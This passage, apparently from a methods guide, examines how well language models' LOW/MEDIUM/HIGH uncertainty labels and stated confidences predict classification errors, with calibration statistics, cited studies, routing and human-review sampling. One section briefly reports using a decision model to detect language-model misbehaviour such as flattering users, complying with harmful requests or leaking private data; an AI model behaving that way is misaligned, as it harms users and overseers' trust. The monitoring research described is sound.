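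An error rate for a rarely used label is hard to interpret without the number of predictions behind it. In the bioassay study by van Weesep and colleagues, all of GPT-OSS 20B's medium-confidence predictions of the assay format contradicted the database. The 95% interval for the error rate would start at 21% if there was only one such prediction, at 57% if there were five, and at 72% if there were ten.

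How researchers select items can also distort the count. For the six assays whose detection method the expert could not determine, 32 of the models' 38 low-confidence answers (84%) contradicted the database. But the researchers selected these assays from cases where the models' majority answer had contradicted the database, so the 84% does not show how often low-confidence answers are wrong in general.

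A single disputed gold label also changes the error rate more when few answers have that confidence level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave medium confidence to its answer for an assay that counts bacterial colonies. The answer was wrong according to the database's label but matched the expert's. Among three medium answers, counting this one as correct instead of wrong would lower the error rate by 33 percentage points.

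Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, report a broader test that used difficulty ratings instead of uncertainty labels. In a two-category task, seven open models judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer and rated the difficulty of each judgment from 1 to 5. For six of the seven models, errors became steadily more common as the stated difficulty rose. But the correlation between an item's average rating and its error rate was weak, at 0.18 to 0.31.

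Stated certainty was less informative in *Illusion of competence*, which tested models on images of cells. The models classified each image and described their certainty in free text, which GPT-4o then sorted into five levels from "very confident" to "very non-confident". The correlation between these levels and correctness was 0.002 for Llama 3.2, 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for Gemini 2.0. After further training on the task, GPT-4o reached 0.20.

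A rare level can be informative even when the correlation between label and error is low, because the correlation depends mostly on the common levels. In the invented table, the error rate rises tenfold, but the correlation is only 0.24 when LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH are scored as 1, 2 and 3. The correlation of 0.20 for the further trained GPT-4o could therefore reflect a useful difference between levels. The other three correlations are so close to zero that a useful level would have to be very rare.

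### Does HIGH come back when the model is asked again?

A HIGH label that disappears on a second request is usually weaker evidence of an error than one that recurs. The HIGH group from one run can mix items that the model consistently labels HIGH with items that got the label by chance. Suppose eight of the 1,000 items get HIGH in every run, and five of those eight are wrong. Each of the other 992 items has a 1 in 500 chance of getting HIGH in each run, whether it is right or wrong.

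A run then produces about ten HIGH items with about five errors, much like the invented table. In a second run, the eight items that are consistently labeled HIGH get the label again, and 63% of them are wrong. The two that got it by chance almost certainly lose it, and their chance of being wrong is about 6%, no higher than for other items not labeled HIGH.

How much it matters that an item loses its HIGH label depends on why labels vary between runs. In the opposite case, every wrong item has the same 7.4% chance of a HIGH label in each run, and every right item has the same 0.5% chance. Losing the label in a second run would then lower an item's chance of being wrong only from 50% to 48%, while a second HIGH would raise it to 93%. Repeating the run for all ten HIGH items helps distinguish the two cases, because about eight labels would return in the first case and usually none in the second.

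Repeated runs are still needed when the temperature is set to 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates as other sources of variation. It suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the responses vary. It also warns that caching, where the service returns a stored reply to a repeated request, makes a model look more stable than it is. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites research in which the output of hosted models varied under settings that should have made it identical.

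Decisions can vary little when the same request is repeated. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), five judge models changed their decision on a repeated request in 0 to 5 of 96 cases. GPT-4.1 gave the same baseball rating in all three runs for 87% of the texts. These figures cover only decisions and ratings, and an uncertainty label may be more or less stable than the category it accompanies.

Repeated runs are also a poor substitute for more HIGH items. Zhang and Martinez asked each model for ten judgments of the same item at a temperature of 0.7. The judgments were so strongly correlated that ten of them carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones on the main benchmark. With a correlation ρ between judgments of the same item, the effective number of N judgments is:

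effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If repeated judgments of the same item have a correlation of 0.8, which is typical of these models, ten judgments count as 1.2 independent ones, and more runs cannot raise this above 1.25. Suppose a researcher classifies the ten HIGH items of the invented set ten times each and finds 50 errors in 100 answers. If the answers were independent, the interval for the error rate would be 40% to 60%. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 12 independent answers, and the interval is 25% to 75%, hardly narrower than after a single run.

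## How do the labels compare with calibrated probabilities?

A user can convert LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH into probabilities by measuring the error rate at each level. The conversion adds no information about which items are misclassified.

### Giving each level its measured error rate

The error rates of 5%, 20% and 50% are perfectly calibrated on the invented set of 1,000 items they were measured on. But using them as predictions lowers the Brier score only to 0.0597, from 0.0634 when the overall error rate is predicted for every item.

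The size of the improvement depends on how far each level's error rate is from the overall rate:

improvement = sum over levels of (share of items) × (error rate at the level − overall error rate)²

LOW contributes 0.00029 to the improvement, MEDIUM 0.00157 and HIGH 0.00187, for a total of 0.00373. HIGH accounts for half of the improvement with only ten items because the formula squares the distance from the average. The value of a rare level depends on the measure, however, since nearly all of the benefit for the AUROC came from MEDIUM.

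On new items the improvement is smaller, because the measured rates are themselves imprecise. If the true rates are 5%, 20% and 50%, and a researcher estimates them from N items with the same mix of labels, the imprecision adds this much to the Brier score on average:

(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ N = 0.4575 ÷ N

With 1,000 items, this is 0.0005, an eighth of the improvement. With 100 items, only one of which is HIGH, it is 0.0046, more than the improvement itself. The expected score is then 0.0642, slightly worse than the 0.0640 the researcher would get by using those 100 items to estimate only the overall error rate.

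Even an exact error rate for each label doesn't show which items with that label are riskier. Suppose the 900 LOW items consist of 600 with a 1% chance of error and 300 with a 13% chance. The average is still 5%, but none of these items has a 5% chance of error. A reviewer with time for 400 items would find about 38 of the 68 errors by checking all the HIGH and MEDIUM items and a random 300 of the LOW ones. With a probability for each item, the reviewer could choose the 300 riskier LOW items instead and find about 62.

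### What a coarse scale loses

Three levels allow very few thresholds. In the invented set, the error rate among accepted items is 6.8%, 6.4% or 5%, depending on which levels the user accepts, so a user who wants 4% cannot get it by changing the threshold.

Tied percentages cause the same problem. In the film-review test by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B gave about 140 of the 872 reviews the same percentage, so the share of rejected predictions had to jump from 23.6% to 39.7% to reach 98% accuracy.

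A user could also reject only some of the tied reviews, chosen at random. The published figures imply that about 95% of these reviews were classified correctly, so rejecting roughly 22 of them would bring the expected accuracy to 98%, with about 26% of all predictions rejected. A user who accepts this random choice loses less from the coarse scale than the jump suggests.

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a less arbitrary way to break the ties, which weights each possible digit by the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model writes "95", giving the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0. The weighted confidence is 10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) + 0.9 × 5 = 92.5%.

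On the film reviews, the weighting turned eight distinct values into 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the predictions. That is no better than the random split would do on average. Over four datasets, the weighting raised the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the new distinctions are little help in predicting errors.

A shorter confidence scale is not necessarily worse. When the researchers asked for confidence from 0 to 9, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of predictions rejected was 0.716, compared with 0.713 for a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B had left most of the longer scale unused anyway.

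With three levels, the loss depends heavily on how the model distributes its labels. Suppose a model has an internal uncertainty score that is normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, with the same spread but a mean one standard deviation higher for the wrong ones. The AUROC of this score is 0.76. Suppose also that 6.8% of all answers are wrong and that the model reports only LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, depending on the score.

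| Share of items at LOW / MEDIUM / HIGH | Error rate at LOW / MEDIUM / HIGH | Share of errors at HIGH | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 5% / 21% / 44% | 7% | 0.63 |
| A third each | 2% / 5% / 14% | 69% | 0.72 |

The first row is almost identical to the invented set, so those labels could come from a fairly good internal score that loses most of its value because the model labels 90% of the items LOW. Splitting the items into equal thirds preserves much more of the ranking, although a HIGH item is then wrong only 14% of the time.

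The drop from 0.76 to 0.63 is also about as large as the difference Cook and Song found between token probabilities and five verbal grades. Ties alone could explain a difference that large, but the bell curves are an assumption, and the verbal grades may have lost information in other ways.

### Token probabilities, percentages and repeated samples

A model can provide several confidence signals for the same classification. For the message "I cancelled last week and you still took a payment", it might give the category name "billing" a token probability of 0.55, output a confidence of 90%, and return "billing" in three of four repeated runs. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared such signals on the sentiment of film reviews (one dataset with two grades and one with five), the relevance of products to a search, and the topics of questions. Their prompt asked for the confidence percentage after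 the category. The table gives averages over the four datasets for Qwen3-32B, with the cost relative to asking for the category alone.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the category | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated percentage | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Average of four stated percentages | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
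| Percentages for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |

Asking for the two most likely categories, each with a percentage, worked best on both measures and took far less compute than sampling. It also had the best AUROC and ECE with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.710 and 0.131, compared with 0.691 and 0.184 for an ordinary percentage). Having to name a second category may help the model with messages that fit both billing and cancellation.

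Agreement among samples did worst, although it required four answers instead of one. With two categories, four samples can split only 4 to 0, 3 to 1 or 2 to 2, so agreement has just three levels. More samples would give more levels, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the samples agree perfectly and the measure misses the error.

The result for token probabilities contradicts Cook and Song, who found them better at ranking errors than verbal grades. Farr and colleagues also got mixed results, which depended on the model and on how they calculated the score. Token probabilities are not always better than verbal grades, so a user with access to both needs to compare them on the task at hand.

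They were more useful than stated confidence in a study of financial news. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as positive or negative for a company's share price. They measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, which for two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

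Entropy is 1 when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%, and 0 when one is certain. The share price on the same day served as the gold label. Accuracy fell steadily from about 64.7% in the fifth of predictions with the lowest entropy to about 51%, barely better than a coin flip, in the fifth with the highest. Share prices also react to much that is not in the news item, so part of the error rate does not reflect on the classifier.

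The comparison with stated confidence came from a second experiment, which used investment returns instead of error rates. The researchers simulated buying shares with positive overnight news and betting against shares with negative news. They judged the results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a risk-free investment by how much the return fluctuates. Trading on all predictions gave a ratio of 4.24, and trading only on those with confident token probabilities gave 5.15. Trading only on those with high stated confidence gave no higher return than trading on all predictions, and a significantly lower ratio.

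The two signals rank the predictions in broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so the remaining differences must have mattered for the returns. Chen and colleagues found one possible cause of these differences. They had a model classify the same news items repeatedly and state its confidence after each category, and the stated confidence averaged 0.034 higher after "positive" than after "negative".

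They regard this as a bias because they think the uncertainty should depend only on the news item. However, if "positive" is the more likely answer for an item, a model should be more confident after giving it, so some difference in uncertainty between the two answers is legitimate. Having the model write the uncertainty label before the category avoids the issue.

Token probabilities have a clearer advantage where false alarms must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested models on two such tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that their source does not support. They measured the share of unsafe texts or unsupported answers that models found while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the acceptable ones. This share was substantially higher with token probabilities than with stated confidence, and on several datasets models using stated confidence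 found none.

Tied confidence scores probably explain such complete failures. Suppose a model classifies 3% of the safe texts as unsafe, all with 95% confidence, and its confidence never goes higher. Any threshold that flags a single text then flags at least 3% of the safe ones, so staying below 1% requires flagging nothing. LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH labels have the same limitation. If more than 1% of the safe texts are classified as "unsafe" with LOW uncertainty, no choice of levels meets the target.

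Token probabilities can lose their advantage when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a category, because the category's probability then mostly reflects the answer that reasoning has already reached. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the model initially assigned a 9% probability of being unsafe to a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools. That probability rose to 99% as the model wrote out its reasoning.

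A version of Llama 8B that the team had trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning but only 13.8% with reasoning, at the same 1% limit on false alarms. Merdjanovska and colleagues observed a similar loss in Qwen3-32B. With reasoning, the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance, while that of its stated percentages hardly changed (0.661 and 0.659). In tests by Chegini and colleagues, stated confidence improved modestly with reasoning. A prompt that asks for an explanation before the category is therefore a poor choice when using token probabilities, but not necessarily when using a stated label.

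Many users cannot choose between labels and calibrated probabilities because they cannot get usable token probabilities from their model. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tried 19 language models through online services and got usable token probabilities from none of them. Chen and colleagues did get them from GPT-4o, so users have to check their particular model and service.

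### Models that return probabilities

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial decision model. A decision model does not write text. It receives an item, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer, along with the chosen answer and an overall confidence. For the message about the cancelled subscription, the result might look like this invented one:

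```
billing 0.52   cancellation 0.41   technical fault 0.05   delivery 0.02
```

Unlike a MEDIUM label, the probabilities also show which other category might be right. The model can only choose from the list of categories, so it never returns an unreadable answer. TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published how it works, so outside tests are the main evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

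Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev with the 19 language models on 7,977 items from 18 social science classification tasks, such as recognising emotions, political ideology and misinformation. The language models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply as the category, as instructed by a line at the end of the prompt. In a check on three tasks with 16 of the models, adding this line changed accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points. Individual results changed more, by a median of 1.7 points in either direction and by 11.4 at most.

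Three of the tasks served as a pilot, and the main comparison used the other 15. Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than every language model. Its median ECE was 0.157, which was better than all but three of the 19 language models, all three of them Claude models. The table shows some of the results, including how often each model was at least 90% confident and how often it was wrong in those cases. All figures are medians over the tasks.

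| Model | ECE | Items with at least 90% confidence | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 37.6% | 18.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74.2% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2% | 36.3% |

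The language models differ from each other much more than the best of them differs from Jev. GPT-5.6 Luna used the top of the scale for most items and was wrong on more than a third of those items, while Claude Fable 5.1 used it for about a fifth and was rarely wrong. Older findings of overconfidence do not apply to every current model, since the three Claude models had good results.

The Claude models' lead is not entirely secure. The uncertainty ranges for Jev (0.108 to 0.233) and Claude Opus 5 (0.046 to 0.137) overlap. When the researchers used bins with equal numbers of items instead of equal widths, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.073 to 0.123 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156, slightly worse than Jev's 0.154. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute this to the models' tendency to state a few round numbers. Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead under every method.

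The ECE figures also leave out items without a usable confidence. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number on 55% of the items, apparently as a refusal to estimate. Jev returned a confidence for every item.

A low ECE did not guarantee useful confidence scores. An independent developer trained an open model with 0.6 billion parameters according to his own reading of TypeSafe's objective. Its median ECE was 0.128, better than Jev's, but it was far less accurate than Jev, and its confidence was almost useless for ranking its answers. It resembles the system that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence for every item.

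### Correcting percentages afterwards

Ibrahim and Zaki also tested how much of Jev's advantage remains once the percentages of the language models are corrected. They used temperature scaling, which adjusts every confidence c with a single number T:

ln(new c ÷ (1 − new c)) = ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ T

A T above 1 pulls confidences towards 50%. Each model's T was the value that best fitted the three pilot tasks, and it was then applied to the other 15. T was 8.4 for Llama 4 Scout, which turns a stated 95% into 59%, and 2.7 for Jev, which turns 95% into 75%.

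| Model | Median ECE before | Median ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 0.060 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 0.076 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.121 |

Several cheap language models overtook Jev in this way, and Llama 4 Scout went from one of the worst results to one of the best. But its AUROC on each task stayed the same, so its confidence is better calibrated while the underlying signal is still weak.

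Replacing LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH with measured error rates is a similar correction, but it adjusts three numbers instead of one. The results for Llama 4 Scout suggest that this can make badly overconfident labels well calibrated. But a median over 15 tasks can hide large errors on individual tasks, and a user normally has only one task.

### The same confidence on different tasks

Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 form a group much like the items a language model labels LOW. For eleven of the 15 evaluation tasks, we can use the published counts to compare this group's error rate with that of Jev's other answers. The less confident answers were wrong more often in all eleven tasks, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The table shows seven of these tasks.

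| Task | Items with a confidence of at least 0.9 | Wrong among them | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Indian English | 29% | 8% | 38% |
| Whether a word has changed its meaning | 22% | 9% | 38% |
| Politeness | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| Emotion | 45% | 29% | 68% |
| Who has more power in a conversation | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 64% | 39% | 50% |
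| Empathy in peer support | 78% | 62% | 67% |

High confidence was a good reason to accept an answer on the first three tasks but a weak one on the last three, although the model, the kind of question and the threshold were the same. An error rate measured on one task can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the developer trained the model for calibration.

On Indian English, Jev had an ECE of 0.063, its second lowest among the evaluation tasks and the best of the 22 models in the main comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to be poorly calibrated there, because models often do worse on dialects. The three Claude models with the best medians had an ECE of 0.265 to 0.280 on the same task. Overall calibration is therefore a poor guide to which model is best calibrated on a particular task.

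Jev's confidence was poorly calibrated on the empathy task, with an ECE of 0.538. The models judged whether a reply in a mental health forum explored the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. The 498 replies were evenly divided among the three categories, but Jev put 422 of them (85%) under "not at all". It was right on 37% of the replies, little better than chance.

The Claude models did no better there. Claude Opus 5 had an ECE of 0.514, and Claude Fable 5.1 had an ECE of 0.518. Gemini 3.8 Flash preferred the same category as Jev. When unrelated models make the same confident mistake, they are probably applying a different definition of the category from the people who assigned the gold labels. The replies fit that definition well, so the models would presumably label most of them LOW uncertainty.

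Confidence also did not reflect disagreement among people. Five annotators had scored each request in the politeness task, and none of the six models Ibrahim and Zaki tested was less confident when the annotators disagreed more. The correlations between confidence and disagreement were at most 0.14, and the only clear ones were in the wrong direction, with slightly higher confidence on disputed requests. Similarly, models in the bioassay study stated high confidence even when two categories fitted equally well.

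### Sending uncertain items to a larger model

Jev's confidence can still be useful for routing, where a user keeps Jev's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other items to a language model. Labelling all 7,977 items cost $0.21 with Jev and between $0.34 and $62.99 with the language models, but Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 evaluation tasks. The table gives median accuracies over the 15 tasks and the cost relative to using the language model for every item.

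| Language model | Threshold for keeping Jev's answer | Accuracy with routing | Language model alone | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.4% | 67.8% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 63.9% | 62.2% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 63.8% | 62.6% | 84% |

With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B, routing was more accurate than the language model alone. Routing can help even though Jev's confidence is imperfect, because Jev is right on some items that the language model gets wrong. On the task about Indian English, for example, Jev alone was right on 106 of the 266 items and the best language model alone on 40. But the gains in the table are small, and the study tried six thresholds on the same items, which tends to make the best threshold look better than it is.

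Routing saves money only if the second model is much more expensive than the first. Gemma 4 31B costs about twice as much as Jev per item, and every item goes through Jev first. At a threshold of 0.8, which sends more items to Gemma, the combination cost 13% more than using Gemma for everything.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that labels its own uncertainty. If it labels only 1% of items HIGH, sending those to a stronger model adds almost nothing to the cost but can correct only the few errors among them. In the invented set, a perfect second model would correct five of the 68 errors, lowering the error rate from 6.8% to 6.3%.

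### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A second study of Jev found that its probabilities ranked items well but were systematically too high or too low on individual datasets. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour in language-model output, such as flattering the user, complying with harmful requests or leaking private information. They collected 7,193 examples from 44 benchmarks and asked Jev how likely it was that the misbehaviour had occurred in each one.

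The median AUROC was 0.886 over the 31 benchmarks that allowed a simple yes-or-no question. This isn't comparable with the AUROCs for uncertainty labels, because it measures how well the probability of "yes" separates misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour, which is the classification itself. The AUROC of a label measures how well it separates the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones.

When Guo, Deng and colleagues kept only the more confident half of Jev's decisions, those with probabilities furthest from 50%, the median error rate fell from 20.7% to 6.7%.

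Across all benchmarks together, Jev looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.047. Its median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.074 because of the small number of items. The overall ECE is lower because errors in opposite directions cancel out when the benchmarks are combined. For example, if Jev's probabilities average 30% on each of two benchmarks, and misbehaviour occurs in 45% of the examples in one and 15% in the other, the overall average is right but each benchmark's average is off by 15 points. Jev's average probability on a benchmark typically missed the true rate by 12.5 points.

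A threshold of 50% therefore flagged too few examples on some benchmarks. Choosing the threshold using ten labelled examples raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793. But the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated gold labels, mostly from four where Jev's probabilities were far too low. On benchmarks with more trustworthy labels, a threshold chosen this way did slightly worse than 50%. Ten examples can correct a threshold that is far off but are too few to improve one that is already about right.

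Rounding Jev's probabilities to nine levels lowered their AUROC only slightly, from 0.971 to 0.962, on a set of human-labelled responses to harmful requests. Nine levels are enough for a good signal if the items are spread over them, but language models rarely spread them that way when stating a level.

### From percentages to three levels

Neither study of Jev had a model label its own uncertainty LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. Ibrahim and Zaki tested percentages, as did Merdjanovska and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues asked for a score between 0 and 1. The calibration results are the hardest to apply to labels, because labels have no numbers attached. The good ECE of Claude Opus 5 does not show that it would choose LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH sensibly, because the model would set the thresholds for those words itself.

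The failures are more likely to carry over to the labels. If a model gives a wrong answer a high percentage because it misunderstands a category, asking it for a word instead gives it no obvious way to correct the mistake. Error rates at LOW should also vary between tasks at least as much as they did for Jev's answers above 0.9, because LOW has no fixed numerical threshold.

Guo, Deng and colleagues tested a scale with three ordered levels, although it described the misbehaviour rather than the uncertainty. Jev classified each response by whether nothing in it matched the misbehaviour, one passage did, or the main content did. When the researchers used the probabilities of all three levels to calculate an average level, the ranking was better than that of the yes-or-no question on 19 of 31 benchmarks and worse on five. When they used only the most probable level, the ranking was worse on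 24 and better on five. The three-level scale therefore lost much of the information only when the researchers discarded the probabilities.

The same approach should work for uncertainty labels wherever token probabilities are available. Suppose a model labels two messages LOW. For the first, it gave LOW a probability of 98% and MEDIUM 2%. For the second, it gave LOW 55%, MEDIUM 40% and HIGH 5%. Weighting each label's error rate in the invented set by its probability gives a 5.3% chance of error for the first message and 13.3% for the second. These estimates would need checking against real errors, and Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the idea only with the digits of a percentage, where it helped a little. It may help more with labels, because far more messages share a label than share a percentage.

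A user who has probabilities can also derive the three levels from them, for example by labeling the least certain tenth of the items HIGH and the next fifth MEDIUM. The user then sets how common HIGH is, so the level still appears even if the model tends to give confident labels. Whether the HIGH items are wrong more often still depends on how good the probabilities are on that task.

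## How can the labels be checked and used on a new task?

Because error rates by level vary between tasks, anyone who wants to rely on the labels has to check them on their own items. A few hundred human labels are enough for a useful check, which goes as follows:

1. Fix the prompt, the model version, the settings and the treatment of unreadable replies.
2. Classify a pilot set, drawn at random from the items the classifier will actually receive.
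3. Count the items at each level. If HIGH is too rare to measure, change the prompt or merge HIGH with MEDIUM now, before seeing any errors.
4. Draw items for human labelling separately from each level, at random within the level. Take a larger share of the HIGH and MEDIUM items than of the LOW ones, and record the shares.
5. Have people label these items without seeing the model's category or uncertainty label, which could sway them.
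6. Compute the error rate by level with confidence intervals, both overall and within each predicted category.
7. Reweight the results to estimate the error rate of the whole set.
8. Decide which levels to review, based on the costs of a review and of a missed error.
9. Repeat the check after any change of model, prompt or data.

The pilot set should have the same mix of categories as the real items, because the error rate can depend on that mix. Hu's *Safety-Flag* had models decide whether to flag texts as unsafe, using seven safety benchmarks with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 84.8% of the harmless texts and missed 7.7% of the harmful ones, an error rate of 46%. If only 5% of the texts were harmful, the same behaviour would give an error rate of 81%. OLMo-2-7B's errors were mostly missed harmful texts, so its error rate would fall from 32%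 to 12%.

Wrong gold labels matter most at LOW, so if a second annotator is available, they should label all the sampled LOW items, not only those where the model and the first annotator disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements can remove false errors, but it can't reveal items that the model and the first annotator both got wrong.

### Reweighting the sample

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 messages and uses the three levels in the same proportions as in the invented set. The user has 400 of them labelled by hand: all 100 HIGH, 100 of the MEDIUM and 200 of the LOW.

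| Uncertainty label | Messages | Labelled by hand | Errors found | Error rate (95% interval) | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 9,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% (3% to 9%) | 45 | 450 |
| MEDIUM | 900 | 100 | 20 | 20% (13% to 29%) | 9 | 180 |
| HIGH | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% (40% to 60%) | 1 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 80 | | | 680 |

The sample contains 80 errors in 400 messages, or 20%, but this is far too high for the whole set because half the sample is MEDIUM or HIGH. Weighting corrects for this by counting each hand-labelled LOW message as 9,000 ÷ 200 = 45 messages, so the ten LOW errors count as 450. Adding the weighted errors from all three levels gives 680, an overall error rate of 6.8%.

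The 95% interval for that rate is about 6.8% plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 messages would narrow the margin slightly, to plus or minus 2.5 points, but would contain only about four HIGH messages. Oversampling HIGH and MEDIUM therefore makes the error estimates for those levels much more precise and the overall estimate slightly less precise. If only the overall rate matters, it is better to label mostly LOW messages.

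The same weights apply within each predicted category, but the samples are smaller. If the 100 HIGH messages divide evenly among billing, cancellation, delivery and technical fault, each category has 25. An observed error rate of 50% in one category then has an interval of 32% to 68%. Samples of this size can still reveal a case like the earlier one, in which HIGH had more errors than LOW only because the model used HIGH more often for a harder category. If the difference between levels disappears within categories, the user should choose messages for review by category rather than by level.

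### Why poor labels do not bias the estimate

Even useless uncertainty labels don't bias the reweighted estimate, because the weights depend only on how many messages the user drew from each level. Poor labels do make the estimate less precise. If 6.8% of the messages at every level are wrong, the estimate will still be 6.8% on average, but its margin of error grows to plus or minus 3.2 points.

A more general version of this correction also works when every item has its own selection probability. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use it to combine a model's predictions with a small number of human labels. Applied to errors, it gives each item a corrected value:

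corrected value = g + (S ÷ π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a guess, based on the model's output, of the chance that the item is wrong. Y is 1 if the item is wrong and 0 if it is right, π is the probability that the item is selected for human labelling, and S is 1 if it is selected and 0 if not. The average of the corrected values estimates the overall error rate.

A correctly classified LOW message has a true value of 0. If its selection probability is 1 in 45 and the guess is 0.05, the corrected value is 0.05 in 44 of 45 draws and −2.2 in the other, which averages 0. If the guess is 0.9, the values are 0.9 and −39.6, which also average 0. The bad guess leaves the average correct but makes the result of any single draw much less precise.

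Wang and Li found that corrected estimates were more accurate when they used the model's probabilities for all categories as the guess, rather than only the most likely category. With the same human labels, using the full probabilities reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% across all nine combinations of three models and three social science datasets.

The correction requires every item to have a known selection probability above zero. A user who spends the whole labelling budget on the least confident items breaks this condition. With 400 labels for the 10,000 messages, they would label all 100 HIGH messages and 300 MEDIUM ones, and find about 110 errors. They would label none of the LOW messages, which contain 450 of the 680 errors, and weighting could not correct for that omission.

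Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested such low-confidence sampling as one way to protect research from labelling errors. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, and checked whether the models' labels led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. One conclusion concerned whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

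The researchers chose texts for human labelling at random, by lowest stated confidence, or with a trained error predictor that used stated confidence. With the predictor, they selected texts in proportion to predicted risk of error, but spread 10% of the selection evenly over all texts so that none was excluded.

The choice among these three made little difference compared with how the researchers then used the human labels. When they replaced the model's labels with human ones where available, 30% to 38% of the tests of nonexistent effects came out significant, instead of the intended 5%. A correction based on known selection probabilities brought this down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections of this kind also increased the share of real effects that the tests missed, by up to 60 percentage points.

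### When does a review pay?

In the invented set of 1,000 items, reviewing the 100 items marked HIGH or MEDIUM finds 23 errors and leaves 45. Whether this is worthwhile depends on costs. Reviewing an item pays if:

chance of error × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

If a missed error costs as much as ten reviews, reviewing saves money at levels with an error rate above 10%. MEDIUM (20%) and HIGH (50%) are above that threshold, and LOW (5%) is below it. These rates are imprecise, but the decision stays the same because the interval for MEDIUM starts at 13% and the one for LOW ends at 7%. Reviewing items at random would lose money, since only 6.8% of all items are wrong.

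The table shows the total cost of reviews and missed errors, with one review as the unit.

| Cost of a missed error | Review nothing | Review HIGH | Review HIGH and MEDIUM | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reviews | 204 | **199** | 235 | 1,000 |
| 10 reviews | 680 | 640 | **550** | 1,000 |
| 30 reviews | 2,040 | 1,900 | 1,450 | **1,000** |

These figures hold only if reviewers correct every error and never introduce one. If they instead correct 80% of the errors but change 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, and a missed error counts as much as 30 reviews, the combined burden of reviews and errors is equivalent to about 1,970 reviews when everything is reviewed and about 1,630 when only HIGH and MEDIUM items are. Reviewing LOW items is then no longer worthwhile because the reviewers introduce nearly half as many errors there as they correct.

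### Does review guided by confidence work in practice?

The evidence is about numerical confidence, not LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH labels, and the benefit varies greatly between models. In Hu's test, six open models output a decision on whether to flag each text, then a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probability of each decision. Averaged over the models, confidence was 94% and accuracy was 74%.

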